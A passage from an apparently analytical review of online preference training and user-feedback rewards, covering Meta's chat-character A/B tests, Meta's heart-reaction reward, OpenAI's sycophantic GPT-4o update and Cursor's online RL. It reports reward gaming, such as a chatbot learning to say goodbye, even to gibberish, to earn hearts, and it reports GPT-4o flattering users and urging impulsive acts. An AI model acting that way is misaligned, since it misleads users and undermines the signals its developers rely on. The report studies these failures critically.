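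| Experiment and starting model | Already trained on preferences? | What was added | Control | Judge and test size | Gain over control | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 52B model | No | RLHF on old and online labels | RLHF on equally many old labels | Crowdworkers' conversations | Clearly preferred | Elo scores in a chart only |
| Guo and colleagues, PaLM 2-XS | No | Online DPO | Offline DPO | Human raters, about 91 prompts (inferred) | 56 points of net preference | ±13 |
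| Lanchantin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | Online DPO | Starting model | GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, 805 prompts | 56 or 31 points | ±3 or ±4 |
| Same experiment | Yes | Online DPO | Offline DPO | GPT-4 Turbo, 805 prompts | 30 points | ±4 |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | DPO on user-guided rewrites | Starting model | 10 people, 500 judgments | Won 72.6% | ±4 to ±8 |
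| Same experiment | Yes | Online DPO with personas | Online DPO without personas | GPT-4 Turbo, 805 prompts | 0.9 points | ±4 |
| Tan and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Unclear | Three online rounds | One offline pass | GPT-4 Turbo, 805 prompts | 1.6 points | ±5 |
| Ye and Benton, Qwen3-8B | Unclear | Grader fine-tuned on fresh reviews | Unchanged grader | Claude Opus 4.1, 150 prompts | 28–36 points in expert score | One or two runs |
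| Same experiment, Haiku 4.5 | Very likely | Grader fine-tuned on fresh reviews | Unchanged grader | Claude Opus 4.5, 60 prompts | 11 points in expert score | One or two runs |
| Same experiment, Haiku 4.5 | Very likely | Updated rubrics | Unchanged grader | Claude Opus 4.5, 60 prompts | About −1 point in expert score | One or two runs |

Gains are largest when the new model is compared with one that had no further training, and they are generally smaller under stricter controls. Among models that were already aligned, the main exception is the 30-point advantage over offline DPO. Most of these results rely on AI judges. The only human study that started from an aligned model had ten participants.

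### Null and negative results

Training on a model's own answers is sometimes worse than training on another model's. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that for Mistral-Base, a model with little previous alignment, DPO worked better on pairs of answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on pairs of its own. The models' own answers worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had instruction training.

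*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* similarly reports that Llama-3 always gained more from training on its own answers than on other models' answers, while Zephyr did so only after an earlier round on other models' answers. The proposed explanation is that a model first has to acquire the preferences, for which other models' answers are better, and then learns more from refining its own. This is encouraging for a company with a finished RLHF model, which should already be at the later stage.

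The type of task may also matter. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) presents evidence that a model's own answers help mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with online DPO beating offline DPO by 5 points on MATH500 but by 12 to 30 points on the two open-ended benchmarks. Even after the correction for length, a bias shared by their reward model and the AI judges could explain this. Having people compare answers from the online and offline models would help settle the question.

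A poor choice of reward model can cancel the benefit. When Tan and colleagues switched to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked near the top of a public benchmark for reward models, the trained policy won 14.75% of its AlpacaEval comparisons without the reference texts and 16.12% with them, compared with 17.11% for the starting model. Neither drop is large enough to prove that training did harm, but neither result shows a gain. Without the references, the answers became twice as long.

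A gain on one benchmark also does not always carry over to another. Tan and colleagues trained the Mistral model on its own answers using six standard preference-training methods, and all six raised its AlpacaEval score. On MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions, five of the six scored below the starting model. Most of these differences were small. The exception was SimPO, which raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 12 points but lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.20 to 5.66 out of 10. The model trained with Tan and colleagues' own method scored 6.27 on MT-Bench but did worse than the starting model on school mathematics and coding.

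The clearest harm appears in an experiment at Meta by Lanchantin and colleagues. Online preference training on chat prompts cut Llama's accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, and on AMC23, a set of competition problems, from 23.7% to 15.0%. The order of training also mattered. Training on maths first and chat second produced a model that scored 78.8% on AlpacaEval but only 33.3% on MATH500, so the second stage had erased all the maths gains from the first. Mixing maths and chat prompts in one run avoided this. That model scored 57.3% on MATH500, close to the 58.7% from training on maths alone, and won 65.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than the model trained only on chat.

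## What did repeated updates achieve for Meta's chat characters?

After the public launch, Meta tested eight new versions of its chat characters on live users, and six of them raised both how often people chatted and how much. It is hard to tell how much of this increase came from online alignment, because each update included other changes too. It is also unclear whether chatting more left users better off.

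Meta's chat characters are AI personas that people can create, share and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, dated from March 2024 to March 2025. Meta developed the first seven before the launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards.

### The update cycle

Each update begins with conversations from the version already in use. Meta filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and balances the sample, for example by capping each character at 3% of the conversations. Annotators then rank alternative answers by how engaging they are, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers. They either judge the last answer in a finished conversation ("static" data) or chat with a character themselves and judge each answer as it comes ("interactive"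 data).

Although most of the conversations come from users, Meta relies mostly on annotators for judgments and trains its main reward models on their rankings. It also trains smaller models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or whether the user will carry on chatting. Meta uses these models only to help choose training examples because it judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

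The new model starts from Llama 3.1 70B rather than the previous version. The first stage is SFT, partly on the highest-scoring of several answers to recent user messages. A small round of DPO then makes urgent fixes to safety and style. The last stage is online reinforcement learning on recent prompts. The model writes only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so training never simulates how the user responds.

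### What the A/B tests measured

In a typical test, Meta gave the new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, then compared the two groups over seven days. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, counting users who never engaged as zero. *Engagement depth* is the average total engagement over the week among users who engaged at all. The total is probably the number of messages a user sent, since an appendix gives "total sends" as its example.

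Depth can mislead because the model a user gets may affect whether they count as active. Suppose 50 active users in the control group send 1,000 messages, an average of 20 each. In an otherwise identical group, the new version discourages ten light users, who would have sent four messages each, from chatting at all. The other 40 still send 960 messages, an average of 24, so depth rises by 20% although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall, so the two metrics need to be read together.

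For both metrics, the lift comes from dividing the test mean by the control mean, which is itself an estimate. If the control mean comes out too low by chance, the lift is inflated by slightly more than an equally large error in the other direction would shrink it. Plausible lifts therefore stretch further above the measured value than below it, which the usual interval, with equal margins on both sides, ignores. Meta uses Fieller's method instead, which keeps every ratio r that satisfies

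(m_T − r·m_C)² / (s_T² + r²·s_C²) ≤ 1.96²

where m_T and m_C are the test and control means and s_T and s_C their standard errors. With means of 22 and 20 and standard errors of 0.4, the lift is 10% and its 95% interval runs from 4.3% to 16.0%. Meta's samples were large enough to make the asymmetry slight. The margins on V14's depth lift, for example, were 4.0 points above and 3.8 below.

### Small preferences before launch, large lifts after it

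Before the launch, Meta relied mainly on human raters, who compared an answer from the new version with one from the old at each turn of a conversation. One of the two answers, picked at random, then became part of the conversation. Raters preferred each version from V2 through V7 over its predecessor in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues don't report the number of comparisons or how they treated ties. Assuming no ties, the power formula gives about 490,000 comparisons to distinguish a true rate of 50.2% from 50% with 80% power, and about 3,100 for a rate of 52.5%. Judgments from the same conversation are probably correlated, which would raise both numbers.

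The six results are more convincing together than separately. If every version had been equally good, the chance of all six win rates exceeding 50% would be 1 in 64. Meta chose each version from several candidates, however, which makes that outcome more likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the five steps from V2 to V7 combined imply that raters would prefer V7 to V2 about 56% of the time. Meta's comparisons with GPT-4o, in which its model's win rate rose from 38.5% to 46.2% over the same period, imply about 58%. So the improvement was probably real, but raters would still prefer V2's answer more than 40% of the time.

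The A/B tests after launch show much larger effects. The table gives each lift with its approximate 95% margin, and the reward model's win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the model scored the new version's answer above the old version's.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Reward model's win rate, user traffic | Reward model's win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
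| V9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of Meta's eight versions improved on both breadth and depth. Meta's headline figure is seven, which is correct for each metric taken alone, but V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had statistically significant gains on both metrics. Meta singles out V11 and V14 as its successes in the report's main text, but V13 had the largest depth gain, the 19.4% given in the abstract.

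If each gain had lasted and built on the one before, the eight updates together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. This estimate is rough because a seven-day test can't show whether a gain lasts after the novelty of a new version wears off. Nie and colleagues also caution that model updates didn't account for all the growth in engagement over this period.

Raters barely noticed the early updates, while users responded strongly to some of the later ones. Few versions had both human comparisons and A/B tests. V2, V3 and V4 did, and small A/B tests measured depth lifts of only 2% to 3% and breadth lifts below 1%. Meta published no human comparisons for the versions with the large lifts, so raters might have noticed V11 easily. A slight advantage in each answer could also add up over a long conversation, or users may have been responding to something the raters weren't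 judging, such as the pictures that characters learned to send.

### How V12 failed

For most versions, the reward model predicted breadth fairly well. V14 and V11 had the largest breadth lifts and the highest win rates on user traffic after V12. V12 won 70.7% of the time, yet breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%. The interval for depth only just excludes zero, and one such result among 16 lifts could easily be chance. The evidence that V12 failed to bring the gain its win rate predicted is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

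Meta had a warning before release, because V12's win rate was only 43.7% on internal traffic from the company's own teams and contractors. Nie and colleagues attribute V12's failure to reward overoptimisation. A second reward model, which compares two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, also favoured V12 on user traffic, 66.8% of the time. But it was trained on the same preference data as the first, so it may have made the same mistakes.

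Meta then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, so that a new version doesn't move too far from the kinds of answers the reward model was trained to judge. Engineers should also treat a wide gap between user and internal traffic as a warning.

Meta's own results only weakly support the win-rate ceiling. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within it, but their table shows V14 above it, with a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. V11 also exceeded it, at 66.5%. A strict limit would have blocked both, though V14 had the largest breadth lift and V11 the second largest. The gap between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes V12, the one failure, more clearly. It was 27 points for V12, compared with 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. But with only one failure among eight versions, almost any rule written afterwards could be made to fit.

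### How much came from the online step?

The A/B tests compared whole versions, which differed in many ways. Besides adding new labels and training examples, Meta fixed specific faults, such as characters answering Hindi speakers in English, and added image generation. V9 let users ask a character for a picture, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. V10 let characters send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of a further 2.1% rise. These figures match the entire breadth lifts of V9 and V10, so there is no sign that better text contributed much to either.

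Two A/B tests each isolated one choice within the online stage. In one, Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint on the same data, one with online DPO and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the scores of all the sampled answers. GRPO raised breadth by 1.5% more than online DPO did.

Meta's cleanest test of fresh data also trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. Recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. The report gives no confidence intervals for these figures, but judging by the margins in the table, the depth result is probably not due to chance, while the breadth result could be.

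A 10.6% gain in depth is more than half of V11's gain, so keeping prompts current seems to help a lot. Each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, including the character's earlier replies, so recent prompts show the model the topics that users now raise and the kind of history it will have to continue.

Repeated updates can also pass on bad habits. In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns.

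Both arms of the prompt test used online reinforcement learning, so the test measures only the value of recent prompts. Measuring the value of the online stage would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and Meta reports no such comparison.

### How quickly the reward models aged

The accuracy of Meta's reward models is better evidence that new labels added information the old ones lacked. In late 2024, Meta trained a series of reward models, each on all the labels collected by then, and measured how often each one agreed with annotators on different batches. The table compares agreement on a new batch before and after Meta added labels from that batch to the training data.

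| New batch | Static data, before | Static data, after | Interactive data, before | Interactive data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 18 November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 29 December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On finished conversations, the older reward models mostly scored between 55% and 60%, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On interactive chats, they were close to 50% within weeks.

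The September reward model's accuracy dropped all at once, which suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities rather than that the model was ageing. It scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches, whereas a steady drift in annotators' preferences should have lowered its score each time. Nie and colleagues likewise conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. New labels also did little for old batches, as accuracy on September's static labels had risen only from 72.5% to 74.2% after three more rounds of data.

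Disagreement between annotators lowers all these figures. Meta had three people judge each pair in a separate sample of user traffic. When it tested a reward model against one of the three labels, chosen at random, training on similar labels raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three people agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. A company that checks its reward model against single labels could easily miss an improvement.

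### What the characters lost on benchmarks

V7, the last version before launch, scored below Llama 3.1 70B on all eight standard benchmarks in Meta's comparison. By V14, most of these gaps had shrunk or disappeared.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
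| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

Training for engagement shouldn't be blamed for the whole drop in mathematics. V2 scored only 35.4% on MATH, and the score rose through most of the later updates. The report doesn't make clear which version of Llama the characters started from. It may have been the pretrained model, without the further training behind the 68.0% score, in which case the characters never had some of the ability they appear to have lost.

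In programming, however, the MBPP score reached 70.0% in V8 and then fell by 14 points over the next six versions, the period when engagement rose most. The score on HumanEval, another programming test, didn't change over that period, so the loss wasn't general. Few people ask a chat character for Python code, but such a loss would be serious for a general assistant updated in this way.

### Does more engagement mean that users benefited?

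Nie and colleagues describe the characters as a source of entertainment, social connection and well-being, but their A/B tests measured only use. The report's best evidence that users benefited comes from other measurements. An AI judge found that 26.6% of V2's answers broke the character's instructions, compared with 5.8% of V8's. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15. People who create a character presumably want it to stay in character and reply, so if they chatted more because it did, engagement reflected something they valued.

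Meta asked the annotators which answer was more engaging, so their ratings are not an independent check on this. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a theoretical paper on online platforms, argues that engagement can fail to reflect benefit when a person's own preferences conflict, as when someone keeps scrolling and later wishes they had stopped. It concludes that engagement is a good proxy for benefit on some platforms and a poor one on others, so judging whether it is a good proxy for chat characters requires evidence about chatbots.

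The most relevant experiment used the same Llama model as Meta's characters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to versions that differed in how "relationship-seeking" they were, meaning how much they showed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and tried to build a bond. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. If it declined steadily, it would have averaged about 10 points over the first seven conversations, so a test as short as Meta's could have measured an advantage more than twice as large as the one that lasted.

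People also grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions and felt sadder when conversations ended, but their emotional and social health didn't measurably improve. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) on emotional health and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) on social health. These intervals are consistent with only small effects in either direction. Kirk and colleagues varied the model's warmth but fixed the daily chat time, so their study doesn't show what happens when an update leads people to chat for longer.

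Time spent did vary in a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it for longer were lonelier and saw less of other people at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for how they had started. But participants chose how long to chat, and loneliness may have led them to chat more. The researchers assigned the interface at random. People given an expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and were slightly less lonely after adjustment for time spent. That adjustment makes the comparison less secure, because the voice affected how long people chatted, but the result gives no reason to think a more engaging design must harm the average user.

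Evidence from a product closer to Meta's is mixed and comes only from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. However, the associations were very small, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being together, so low well-being could have been the cause rather than the result. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that more intense chatbot use went with higher well-being, but that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. People's reasons for chatting may therefore matter as much as how much they chat, and Meta's two metrics record only the amount.

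A lift in Meta's tests is therefore good evidence that people found the new version more appealing that week, but weak evidence that they were better off. The research also gives little reason to assume that the average adult was worse off.

But average engagement can hide how particular groups, such as teenagers, use the characters. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) reports on internal messages, filed in a lawsuit by New Mexico, in which members of Meta's safety staff objected to building companions for romantic and sexual conversations. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the characters, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked the documents, and that even these showed Mark Zuckerberg giving instructions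 not to make explicit characters available to younger users.

In 2025, an internal document revealed that Meta's guidelines allowed "sensual" conversations with minors, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors following reports of problematic chats*. Meta tightened the rules, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a revised version was ready, as The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reports. The suspension meant giving up use that would have counted as a gain in breadth and depth.

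## What happens when users' reactions become part of the reward?

Rewarding a model for users' reactions usually increases those reactions but doesn't always improve the model. In a live test at Meta, Love reactions rose by 28%, from about 1.0 to 1.28 per thousand replies, while the model's helpfulness score fell. OpenAI trained an update partly on thumbs-up data and withdrew it within days because it flattered people, even though users had seemed to like it in a live test.

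### Predicting which replies get a heart

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. The team behind Meta's chat characters, by contrast, kept user signals out of its reinforcement learning rewards.

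Han and colleagues chose hearts after checking which reactions were associated with new users staying, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A first-day heart rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis adjusted for factors such as how many prompts people sent on their first day, but it can't show that replies good enough to earn a heart make people stay. People who already like the product may both give more hearts and be more likely to stay.

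Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so a random million would contain about 1,000. The researchers instead assembled a million examples in which 10% had one. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label y, which was 1 for a heart and 0 otherwise. They then trained a classifier called P[Love], based on Llama 3 8B, to output a probability p that minimises the average of

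−[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

This loss is small when p is near 1 for replies with a heart and near 0 for the others. Hearts are 100 times as common in the training data as in real use, so P[Love]'s scores are far higher than the real frequency of hearts, but they can still rank replies.

Like Baidu's classifier, P[Love] learns from single replies instead of pairs. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Han and colleagues took a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. A classifier trained on these was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a standard reward model trained on the pairs. Real heart reactions are harder to learn from, because most people who like a chatbot's reply leave no reaction, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had judged every answer.

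On later conversations, P[Love] ranked a reply that received a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests, though with only ten versions the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. More importantly, nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of how reliable the score remains once a model is trained to raise it. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

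### What each weighting did

Training started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B and used three rewards: a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model, both trained on annotators' comparisons, and P[Love]. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with the usual KL penalty.

All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

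| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Live Love reactions per thousand replies | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.28 |

The aggressive version earned one extra heart for about every 3,600 replies. The 95% interval for its gain is 0.19 to 0.37 hearts per thousand replies, and the interval for the moderate version's gain is 0.01 to 0.19. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, though one user may send many prompts and give several hearts. The standard error would have to triple before the aggressive version's gain lost statistical significance. The moderate version's 9.7% gain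 (p = 0.034) is much less secure, because it would lose significance if the standard error rose by 8%.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores have no natural zero, but the differences between scores are more informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the gap of 0.07 implies about 52%.

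The safety results are less clear because the paper doesn't give the number of test prompts. A real decline is plausible, though, since users seldom give hearts to refusals, and P[Love] therefore sometimes gives low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

The baseline is close to what a company with an RLHF model would want for comparison. It started from the same instruction-tuned model as the other two versions and went through the same reinforcement learning on annotators' preferences, so extra training can't explain the additional hearts. The experiment therefore measures what a user signal adds to an RLHF procedure. But it used hearts that Meta had already collected, and the paper reports no second round in which users' reactions to the new model could correct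 its mistakes.

Han and colleagues also don't report whether the new versions kept more users. Judging by their retention figures, any effect through hearts would be tiny. If the heart rate in that analysis was the share of replies with a heart, and hearts caused people to stay, an extra 0.28 hearts per thousand replies would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

### How the model gamed the hearts

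People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's replies, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version answered each message with a farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

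The increase in replies containing "bye" explains little of the gain in hearts. If these replies remained twice as likely as others to receive a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of all replies would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. When the researchers read samples of the replies, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may be part of what users want.

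Shorter conversations could explain more of the gain. Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt, so a model that ends conversations early can raise its rate without earning more hearts. Suppose 1,000 conversations have ten replies each and produce ten hearts in total, a rate of 1 per thousand replies. If the conversations shrink to eight replies each and still produce ten hearts, the rate rises to 1.25. With the number of hearts unchanged, a 22% fall in conversation length would produce the entire 28% lift. The paper doesn't report hearts per user or conversation length, either of which would help settle this.

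According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), such problems arise because what people write depends on the model's previous replies. Even when a company randomly assigns users to two models, the models soon receive different prompts. Dividing outcomes by the number of users the company assigned to each model avoids the problem with the denominator, because the model can't change that number.

Lowering the weight on P[Love] stopped the repetitive farewells, but the moderate-weight model still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. As future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding the Love score only when the helpfulness score is also high. A helpfulness model should penalize a farewell when the user has just asked a question, but not when the user is leaving.

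### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Days later, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the new version as overly flattering or agreeable and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's more detailed account from 2 May, added that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

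The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable reply. Neither account describes a version trained without the ratings, so the size of their effect is unknown.

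Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but a hypothetical example shows how the combination could still fail. Suppose the original reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts that difference by 0.4 points towards flattery. Suppose also that the starting model gives the two replies equally often, and that β is 0.5 in the earlier formula for the best policy. The probability of the honest reply is then 88% under the original reward, 77% after any one change, 60% after two and 40% after all three. A team that tested each change separately would still see the honest reply most of the time.

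OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Expert testers also chatted with the model. Some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

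The company had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back a model with good test results. It launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. The ratings had just become part of the reward, so good ratings in the tests were partly what the model had been trained to get. A short test also gives people little time to discover how a model behaves. *When Both Sides Adapt* makes this point about improvements, which may not show up until users learn what a new model can do, but the point applies equally to harms that depend on how people come to rely on a chatbot.

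After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to spot checks by experts, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to explain the known limitations of future updates. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give users'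 long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

The baseline was a deployed commercial assistant that OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning on several rewards, so it closely resembles an RLHF model. The episode is strong evidence that users can react positively to a worse model. But OpenAI gives each major update new post-training, and this one changed several things at once, so we can't tell what the thumbs-based reward would have done alone. OpenAI also published no figures for the A/B test or the amount of flattery.

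### Cursor Tab: fewer suggestions, not many more accepted

User signals can be closer to what matters when people use a model for work. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. In September 2025, Cursor announced a new Tab model trained on which suggestions people accepted.

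Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only if the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

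Cursor's training is online in a stricter sense than Meta's experiment. The method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor sends each new checkpoint to users and collects their responses before the next training step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Cursor doesn't specify in its post whether the 28% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, though a relative increase is the more natural reading. If it is relative, the number of accepted suggestions grew by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, of which users would accept 303 and reject 487, down from 700. Programmers would get about as much useful help with 30% fewer unwanted suggestions. If the increase was 28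 percentage points, the accept rate in this example would rise from 30% to 58%, and the number of accepted suggestions would grow by about half.

On the relative reading, a nearly perfect filter could have produced almost the same result by hiding 210 suggestions that users would have rejected. Jackson and colleagues considered a separate filter, which they believe GitHub's Copilot used in 2022, but preferred to change the model itself. They report no comparison between the two approaches, no sample size or confidence interval, and no description of how they compared the old and new models. With so many requests a day, chance is unlikely to explain the result, but differences between the users or periods compared would matter if Cursor didn't assign the models at random.

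The post doesn't explain how Cursor trained the previous Tab model, and a model that predicts code edits is very different from an RLHF chat model. Tab's result mainly shows that user signals can teach a model when to offer nothing, which ordinary comparisons between two answers don't cover.

### Composer: training on users every five hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands to complete a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a developer can simulate a computer much more easily than the person using it, so training with real users removes the mismatch between simulated and real users. They turn billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, update the model, check it for regressions on coding tests, and deploy the result. The cycle takes about five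 hours.

An A/B test of Composer 1.5 produced the following changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, sample sizes or starting rates, and don't state whether the first two changes are relative. If they are relative, and users previously kept 80% of edits and sent a dissatisfied follow-up 10% of the time, the new figures would be 81.8% and 9.7%. Detecting these differences with 80% power would take about 7,300 independent edits and 142,000 independent interactions per arm. Cursor has enough traffic for both, so the effects are probably real, but the post doesn't include the data to confirm it. The lower latency also makes the other results harder to interpret, because a faster agent might annoy users less even if its code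 were no better.

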